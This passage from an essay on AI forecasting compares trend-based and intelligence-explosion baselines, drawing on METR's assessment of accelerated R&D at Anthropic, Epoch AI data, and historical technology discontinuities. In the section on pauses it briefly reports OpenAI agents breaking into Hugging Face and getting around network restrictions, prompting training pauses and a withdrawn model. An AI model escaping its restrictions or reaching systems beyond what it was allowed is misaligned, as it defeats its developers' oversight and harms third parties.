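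Another measure showed less change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate, well within the margin of error, and roughly on it at 80 percent.

The AI Futures team was also losing confidence in time horizons as a basis for its dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that nobody knew what length of task corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length did. The team now preferred "coding uplift", which is how many times as fast engineers at AI companies work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the team extrapolated the amount above 1. If uplift is 1.5 and the 0.5 above 1 doubles every six months,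 uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

The new method avoids a doubtful conversion but requires a good measurement of uplift, which is hard to get. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that people calibrate such answers badly.

By August the team's dates were only slightly earlier than in April, and the team was somewhat more confident in them. Three months later it revised them sharply. Changes this large are a reason to distrust any plan that depends on a particular year, whichever baseline it starts from.

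### One jump, two lines or a curve

Fast progress alone does not indicate an intelligence explosion, which requires the rate of progress to keep rising. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has looked for such a pattern. Its Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

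Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures, using data from 2023 onward. It judged each curve by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and testing how well it predicted the rest. Three measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests.

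Across these three, the best fit was two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as steeply as the other, so it combines both forms of discontinuity. Even on the shallower line, the time horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals.

A new technique that raised the rate of progress once could explain this pattern without any feedback from AI to AI research. But two straight lines joined end to end can look like an accelerating curve for years. In the invented example below, one index gains 10 points in the first year and 20 in every later year. The other also gains 10 points in the first year, but each later gain is 40 percent larger than the one before.

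| Year | Total gain with one change of pace | Total gain with steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 24 |
| 3 | 50 | 44 |
| 4 | 70 | 71 |
| 5 | 90 | 109 |

The totals differ by about six points in the second and third years and are almost equal in the fourth. Epoch's uncertainty about a single model can be larger than six points. Its interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. An observer might therefore be unable to tell the two cases apart until the fifth year.

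Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is good evidence against projecting the pace of 2023 unchanged. It mildly supports the gradual-change baseline, because a faster but steady trend explains the data at least as well as an explosion. It can't rule out a later explosion, since most of the data come from years when AI contributed little to research.

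The same problem arose on a smaller scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. *AI 2027* would suggest a faster trend, while a single improvement in method would produce a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* examined whether Anthropic's scores showed a faster trend or a jump, but one model was not enough to tell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence came on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessors had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

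The headline estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method comes from educational testing. It places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty, so that a model can receive a score even if it took only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The calculation then has three steps:

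1. Plot the scores of Anthropic's models against time.
2. Fit one straight line before October 2025 and another after it.
3. Divide the second slope by the first.

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

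That range reflects choices in the analysis as well as noise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the lower all-developer figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than those of other companies.

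The best evidence for a lasting change of rate comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and which outsiders cannot test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thought the internal models ruled that reading out.

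### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of them could explain why it had lasted. This argument by elimination depends on METR having considered all the serious alternatives.

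Employees gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A large gain for one person can also produce a much smaller gain for a project. If coding takes 45 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, coding 12 times faster makes the project only 1.7 times faster.

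Employees told METR that AI still worked mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

METR also warned that it might be overstating the change. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

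The largest weakness is that readers can't check the main argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

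Even so, this is the best evidence yet for the feedback loop central to *AI 2027*. Outsiders with unusual access to an AI company found that its AI was probably speeding up its AI development substantially. This finding strengthens the case against baselines that leave out AI's contribution to research.

### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures team responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's two estimates into a pace of progress 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. The team concluded that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

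The size of the lead depends on the conversion. The speed-ups in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms, which supply about half of its progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to run 2.4 times faster:

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7

The scenario has an algorithmic speed-up of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and a straight line between the two reaches 2.4 in August or September 2026. By this rough estimate, Anthropic was close to the scenario's schedule in October, not five months ahead of it. Lifland and his colleagues had published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Even being on schedule would be a striking recovery, because progress had been running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

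They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Other people who worry about AI takeover were also alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine pointed out that most people in this small community still expected such dangers in a few years, and that one sceptic of an explosion thought the METR report was "missing too much".

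Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but not the new central date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline rather than a possibility. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than that, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later. In effect, he advised planning for an intelligence explosion without forecasting one.

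METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, but an explosion depends on how much the next improvement will add to that speed. Two companies could both work twice as fast as they would without AI, and so get the same measurement, while only one of them accelerates. In this example, each doubling of software quality takes 1.8 times as much research as the one before. If a doubling raises the first company's speed from 2 to 2.2, its next doubling takes 1.8 / 1.1, or about 1.6 times as long. The second company's speed rises from 2 to 4, so its next doubling takes 1.8 / 2, or 0.9 times as long, and progress accelerates.

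### Older evidence that still stands

Several documents from the late summer of 2026 seemed to favour gradual change. In its August public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. TheZvi cites the card for a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

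METR's work supersedes part of this. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the August report that was less certain than the public one. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

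The system card's claim is more defensible than the headlines suggest, because it concerned acceleration caused by AI. On METR's central figures, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and other causes supply the rest. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so its estimate can't settle whether the company has crossed it.

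Also in September, Cunningham and co-authors judged the feedback still too weak to sustain itself, and Naam estimated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. METR's result does not refute either argument, because a company can double its speed while its feedback remains too weak, as the first imaginary company does. But it makes the conclusion that the feedback is too weak less secure. If AI contributed little to Anthropic's progress in 2025 and made it 1.7 times as fast a year later, the feedback has been strengthening, and a September estimate may not hold for long.

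In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added newer data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that real tasks were messier than test tasks and that AI could handle only much shorter ones. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He blamed a selection effect, since people who build tests choose tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

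Naam and METR studied different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be right. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released anything comparable, while METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Which finding matters more depends on what AI research consists of. Progress in making training runs cheaper is easy to measure, so AI could soon speed up that work. Deciding which line of research to pursue is much messier, and if progress depends mainly on such decisions, Naam's data are the better guide. The evidence at the end of 2026 supports a rapid trend driven partly by AI, but it does not establish that the trend will sustain its own acceleration.

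### How cautious forecasters did

Forecasters who expected slow progress have generally done badly over short periods. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to TheZvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra had to revise her 2026 forecasts early in the year, after models improved faster than she had expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* ranks her third among 421 people who made predictions about 2025.

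The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are closer to the AI Futures team's than they appear, because the institute requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate AI research well before that.

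No result from 2026 can refute a median forecast of 2050, but the institute has concluded from recent test results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts who underestimate progress over the next year may also have dated later events too late. This doesn't necessarily follow, because meeting a professional standard in every occupation depends on abilities that the tests may not measure. The record is therefore evidence against gradual baselines that assume slow technical progress, but much weaker evidence against those that rely on slow adoption.

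### Pauses, a withdrawn model and scarce memory

Some of the year's events came from outside the technical trend. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. TheZvi's *AI #188* attributes the withdrawal to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended.

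The interruptions were serious, but so far they have only delayed a continuing trend by weeks or months. TheZvi's *AI #196* records that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. METR also found a faster pace at Anthropic despite the year's disruptions.

A shortage of memory chips in 2026 was a more familiar kind of economic shock. Demand from AI data centres, which need large quantities of memory, contributed to the shortage, much as growing demand had tightened the oil market before 1973.

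*AI 2027* made little allowance for the shortage because it assumed computing power would keep growing on trend through 2027. It was closer on the pauses but got the order wrong. Its vote on whether to slow down comes in October 2027, when the explosion is well under way, but a company actually stopped some of its own training more than a year earlier, while AI was still mainly an assistant.

The gradual-change baseline could accommodate both kinds of delay, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits from outside the laboratory to slow AI down. But they did not describe these particular events, and the cause of the pauses fits poorly with their central case. That case assumes that people keep control of AI systems, whereas OpenAI paused because its agents had repeatedly escaped the restrictions it had set. The low economic estimates include no such events.

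The AI Futures team allowed for one shock in November, when it stated that its forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. The condition resembles an item on Kahn and Wiener's list of exclusions, but the excluded event was already under discussion. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A reader who remembers the year 2027 but forgets the condition will repeat the mistake of people who used the American population projection of 1935.

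## Which default handles discontinuous technology better

A planner wants a baseline that is accurate, whose errors show up early, and that doesn't distort readers' expectations or leave the planner unprepared for a disaster. A baseline can meet some of these criteria and fail others, so the forecasting record since April 2025 could not settle which baseline is better even if it were much longer.

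### How often technologies jump

The accuracy of a trend baseline depends on how often technologies leave their trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often this happened in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The study measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of ordinary progress in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

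| Size of jump | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 88 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 14 |

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, produced one of the largest jumps. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. For a short message, the cable was worth 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but for a long one it may have been no improvement. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month.

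The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, advanced explosive power per unit of weight by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Over roughly a thousand years, chemists had raised it from about half to twice that of TNT. The 1945 weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. However, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost over ordinary explosives.

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a large, robust jump, and it usually began with a famous invention and then chose something to measure. The 32 percent of trends in the table with such a jump (12 in 38) is therefore not the chance that a new technology will have one. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. The 16 trends that concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while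 the other 22 averaged 0.7.

The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or a chance of about 1 percent in any decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the trend's total progress. In a field that advances as fast as AI, a decade may bring far more progress than a decade of shipbuilding did, so the yearly rate could underestimate the chance of a jump.

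In the LessWrong debate *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one commenter tried to avoid the selection problem by listing 50 technologies that he considered random enough. He judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had plausibly had a big discontinuity. His sample is probably fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgements were much rougher. For example, he thought the type of transistor used in integrated circuits might have brought a big jump. Another participant replied that the number of computations a dollar could buy had grown at practically the same rate before and after that transistor was invented in 1959. Even if 24 percent is right, it is the chance of a jump at any time in a technology's history. The chance of a jump at one particular point, such as when AI becomes able to do AI research, should be lower unless there is a special reason to expect one there.

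On this evidence, a continued trend is usually the more accurate baseline for a single measure of a technology over ten or twenty years. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten or more years' progress in either, but two trends are too few to say much about AI.

### Jumps and feedback

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can object that these are the wrong cases, because cables and bridges did not design their successors, as AI might. The study also counted jumps in level, whereas an explosion is a change in the growth rate. If each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive slightly sooner, progress could become extremely fast without any single step being far ahead of the last, and the study's method might not detect it.

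Whether the growth of British warships looks discontinuous depends on the curve used as a baseline. Their size grew faster and faster between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. That growth includes many jumps of more than ten years' progress relative to linear or exponential trends, but none relative to a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was about 400 years ahead of the linear or exponential trend and 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. According to Grace, it apparently took some forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The hyperbola fit the past better than the exponential did, but would have been a very poor guide to the next few decades.

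AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers the objection about feedback by noting that positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and long enough to dominate events. It concedes that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity by its measure, though it might look much like one to people living through it. Anyone who expects this feedback loop to be exceptional therefore needs a further reason. The group would accept either a strong argument that the loop will be unusually fast and persistent or a model based on measured relationships that implies very fast growth.

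The reply puts the burden of proof in the right place, but AI Impacts counted jumps, not feedback loops, so no figure supports "very rarely". The group also wrote the page when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Grace later concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. METR's work at Anthropic has since supplied some of the evidence the group asked for, but not on whether the loop will persist. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the study's four main authors before he led *AI 2027*, so a person can evidently know this history well without adopting a trend baseline.

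### Why a good forecast can be a bad plan

Suppose that an intelligence explosion by some date really has a 30 percent chance, and three forecasters give it 5, 30 and 90 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast *f*, the expected score is:

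0.3 × (1 − f)² + 0.7 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.3)²

| Forecast | Score if the explosion happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The forecaster who says 30 percent has the best expected score, and the one who says 5 percent is not far behind. But the 30 percent forecaster cannot get the best actual score, because the 90 percent forecaster scores best if the explosion happens and the 5 percent forecaster scores best if it doesn't. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of who judged the odds well, and it favors more extreme forecasts. This makes it a poor way to choose between two baselines.

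Now suppose that a government can prepare at a cost of 1 and avert a loss of 20 if the explosion comes. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 5 percent, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. At the true chance of 30 percent, it saves 6 on average for an outlay of 1. The 30 and 90 percent forecasters would both recommend it, although the first is far more accurate. The 5 percent forecaster, who is the second most accurate, would be indifferent. That forecaster's error of 25 points worsens the Brier score only slightly, but it could lead the government not to prepare and so to lose everything the preparation would have saved.

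The example assumes that preparation works completely, does no harm, costs the same whether or not the explosion comes, and has to be bought in advance. Weaker assumptions change the answer quickly:

- If preparation works only half the time, it averts an average loss of 10, and the threshold rises to 10 percent.
- If it works every time but does harm worth 3, its full cost is 4 and the threshold is 20 percent.
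- If it works half the time and also does that harm, the threshold is 40 percent, and preparing no longer pays at a 30 percent chance.

Harm of this kind is quite possible with AI. A government that expects an intelligence explosion might rush its own AI programme to avoid losing a race, and make the danger worse. AI companies could also record how much of their research AI systems do. By contrast, this would take little money or effort and harm hardly anyone, so it is worth doing even if an explosion is very unlikely.

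The calculation also doesn't favour treating the explosion as the central case. A planner who expects gradual change but gives an explosion a 30 percent chance will buy the same preparation. A planner who is too sure of an explosion will neglect other things. For example, a school reform might cost 1 and return 4, but only if no explosion occurs. With a 70 percent chance of no explosion, its expected return is 2.8. Someone who gives an explosion a 90 percent chance will expect a return of 0.4 and cancel the reform.

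Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still make different decisions, because they weigh security against innovation differently. They also think forecasters are partly to blame for being ignored. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening is of little use to an official unless the forecaster explains how a particular decision would change that chance. Their advice on timing suggests that preparation does not always have to come first. They would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, but let workforce programmes respond to job losses that have already appeared. Retraining can still help people after they lose their jobs, while a safeguard against a dangerous system is of little use once the system has caused the damage.

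### How soon an error comes to light

A trend baseline gives observers a line to compare with the data, which ought to make errors easy to find. But they can call the first deviation noise, or accept it as a one-off jump and move the line up, and either way they keep the old slope.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show the danger of assuming that a past trend will continue. From 1911, physicists slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures. They understood the accepted theory, which dated from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. AI Impacts calculates that this was only 26 years ahead of the trend, which many forecasters would have put down to luck. The next year another ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of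 progress at the previous rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year.

For high-temperature superconductivity, a surprise-free projection would have been worse than a naive one, because the accepted theory ruled out what happened. The best warning in 1986 was that the new superconductor was a ceramic, which nobody had expected, and that similar ceramics had yet to be tried. A forecaster who watched only the size of the deviation from the trend would have missed that warning.

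Grace found that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump, out of 20 trends that had jumps. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check, and there are clear exceptions. The Egyptian pyramids raised the record height from 13 metres to 146.5, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Still, it is unsafe to assume that the old rate will resume after a jump.

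Some jumps are visible in advance to anyone who follows more than one trend. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An unpowered missile has to fly at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any aircraft of the day. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, so the jump had to come once rockets had the range. Someone tracking only the fastest Atlantic crossings would not have seen it coming. Wack's team reasoned the same way about oil, and the method requires only trend data.

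An explosion baseline has the opposite weakness. If the explosion does not arrive on time, its supporters can keep the theory and move the date, because each delay looks like a small timing error. The AI Futures team treated its first-year shortfall as a delay of some months, which is reasonable after one year but would not be after ten.

How much a delay should count depends on how widely the forecaster spread the dates. Suppose she is 80 percent confident that an explosion is coming and thinks it equally likely in each of the next four years. After three years without one, she should be only 50 percent confident:

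(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.5

If she had spread the same 80 percent evenly over ten years, three uneventful years would leave her at 74 percent. A wide spread may well be the more honest forecast, but it takes longer to refute. In both cases, every year without an explosion is some evidence against the theory as well as against an early date.

According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too highly for the test to separate them. A benchmark chosen to check a forecast that runs to 2030 can therefore stop being useful before then. Sarma and colleagues also think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrived in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that can detect a break in a trend as well as extend it.

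### What scenarios do to their readers

The concern that readers will overlook a projection's conditions has so far rested on anecdotes, such as the reviewer who repeated Kahn and Wiener's figures without their conditions. Few experiments have tested this, and most of them did so indirectly.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) studied the experience closest to reading a scenario. In two studies, one on science funding and one on satellites, participants worked with an AI system to write a personal story about a future risk. The system supplied most of the structure and physical detail, and the participants supplied the first-person view and the emotion. Both risks then felt closer to them. But a risk can feel closer without seeming more probable, and unlike readers of *AI 2027*, the participants helped write the stories. The paper explains a difference in results between the two topics by noting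 that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage and that opinions on it depended more on ideology. A scenario may therefore have less effect on readers who already have settled views.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides direct evidence on probabilities, though from a Harvard event where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median probability that people gave to an existential catastrophe from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Those who already knew the subject moved less. The paper interprets the change as people updating their beliefs. Some may have been, but people who attend such a talk are not typical, and a before-and-after survey cannot separate the effect of a good argument from that of a persuasive speaker or a wish to agree. The survey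 does show that a single evening can move stated probabilities by as much as some forecasters move theirs in a year.

Random assignment is a better method because it can isolate the effect of a text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each read one of four texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was an ordinary magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. But none of the four was an equally vivid story of gradual change, so the experiment cannot show whether an explosion baseline distorts expectations more than a trend baseline does. To test that, researchers would have to write one scenario of each kind, equal in length and detail, assign them to readers at random, and compare the readers' probabilities with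 those of the scenario writers.

Until someone does this, the argument rests on how the two baselines are usually written. Explosion scenarios tend to be dramatic stories that date events to the month, and such stories are likely to make readers think those events more probable. Trend baselines are often just a line on a chart or a phrase such as "progress continues". They may mislead less visibly, since readers won't doubt an assumption they never notice. The oil planners of 1972, for example, believed in cheap oil without a vivid story.

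### The required conditions of both paths

Shell's planners tested the future their company favoured by listing everything it required. People often apply this test to an intelligence explosion and then accept gradual change by default. This is unfair because gradual change has requirements too.

A comparison of the two futures should state each one precisely and give both the same number of conditions. In the explosion case, AI does most AI research by the end of 2030, and progress has kept accelerating through several doublings of software quality. In the gradual case, AI improves and spreads over the same period without runaway feedback, while institutions adapt and stay in control. The chances in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a condition holds if all those above it in the same column hold.

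| Explosion by 2030 | Chance | Gradual change to 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research, including the choice of what to study | 0.8 | No intelligence explosion occurs | 0.7 |
| Each gain speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it | 0.6 | Organisations keep their safeguards where mistakes are serious | 0.8 |
| Software can keep improving without a matching increase in chips | 0.7 | No war or financial crash breaks the trend | 0.75 |
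| No war, shortage or deliberate pause stops the process | 0.9 | People keep control of AI systems | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.30 | All four | 0.38 |

The evidence on the conditions for an intelligence explosion is mixed. METR's and Naam's findings support opposite conclusions about the first condition. On the second, a participant in the LessWrong debate argued that diminishing returns work in roughly the same way whether engineers or the AI system find the improvements. If so, a system would not escape them just by improving itself. The third condition addresses the sceptics' usual objection that nobody can build better chips fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes another route, in which AI systems find network architectures and training methods that make better use of existing hardware. This route does not require new factories,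 but it still requires experiments.

With these numbers, both paths are plausible, but neither is likely. The remaining 32 percent goes to futures that fit neither baseline: a crash in AI investment, a war, a rush to drop safeguards, or a loss of control over AI systems without an intelligence explosion. A reader could choose other numbers, but to make the gradual path more likely than not, they would have to be quite confident about institutions and markets as well as sceptical about technology.

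Makrehchi offers some support for such confidence. He argues that history contains no true singularity, because societies eventually developed new rules and institutions to absorb even the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. But he says this took decades for printing, and the gradual path to 2030 allows four years for adjustment. He too concludes that planners should prepare for both gradual and discontinuous change.

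### A combined procedure

Neither baseline passes all four tests, but a planner can use both. The following procedure keeps a central case and limits the damage if that case is wrong.

1. **State the conditions.** Write down what the central case and its main rival each require, in equal detail.
2. **Give each case a probability.** Include one for "neither". In the example above, gradual change would be the central case at 38 percent, with an explosion at 30 and everything else at 32. Published numbers also stop readers from supplying their own.
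3. **Name dated observations that would change the central case.** Decide beforehand how likely each observation is under each case.
4. **Plan separately for shocks from outside the technology.** A war or a credit crisis could upset both cases, and neither gives much warning of it.

The third step does most to prevent excuses. Suppose a planner picks this observation: by the end of 2027, outside researchers find that AI is making progress at a leading company at least three times as fast as it would be without AI. She thinks this has a 60 percent chance if an explosion by 2030 is coming and a 15 percent chance if it is not. Starting from 30 percent, her new probability is:

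- If researchers find it: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 63 percent
- If they look and do not find it: (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 17 percent

The first result makes the explosion her central case. The second counts against the explosion itself, so she cannot dismiss that result as a delay. Her two estimates may be poor, but she made them before knowing the result. She also needs an observation to test the gradual case that is unrelated to the speed of research, such as whether hospitals or armies let AI make serious decisions without review by a given date.

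### The procedure in early 1973

Hindsight can easily bias a test based on the oil crisis. To limit this, the planner in this exercise may use only what was known by the end of March 1973, must include the evidence against a crisis, and gets no credit for predicting the month it began.

Her central case is that oil stays cheap until 1985. That requires enough oil from every major region, exporters willing to pump it, and no serious interruption. By March 1973 she could have known that the United States had run out of spare production capacity, that Libya had cut its output and that Kuwait had frozen its own. She could also have read a February 1972 interview in *Platt's Oilgram*, an industry newsletter. Wack quotes the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, as saying in it that leaving crude in the ground would be "by far more profitable" than selling it and banking the money. But other evidence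 supported her central case. The 1967 embargo had failed, Adelman expected competition to bring prices down, and several exporters badly needed the income.

Any figure chosen today for the probability she should have given to a sharp price rise by 1980 is suspect. It is safer to ask how low that probability could have been without changing her decision. If more flexible refineries cost 1 and would avert a loss of 20, they are worth building at any probability above 5 percent, and it is hard to see how anyone who took Yamani and the missing wells seriously could have chosen a lower figure. If the refineries cost 10, the threshold is 50 percent, and a claim that she would have built them is probably hindsight. The procedure therefore makes a good case for cheap preparation in 1973 and a much weaker one for expensive preparation.

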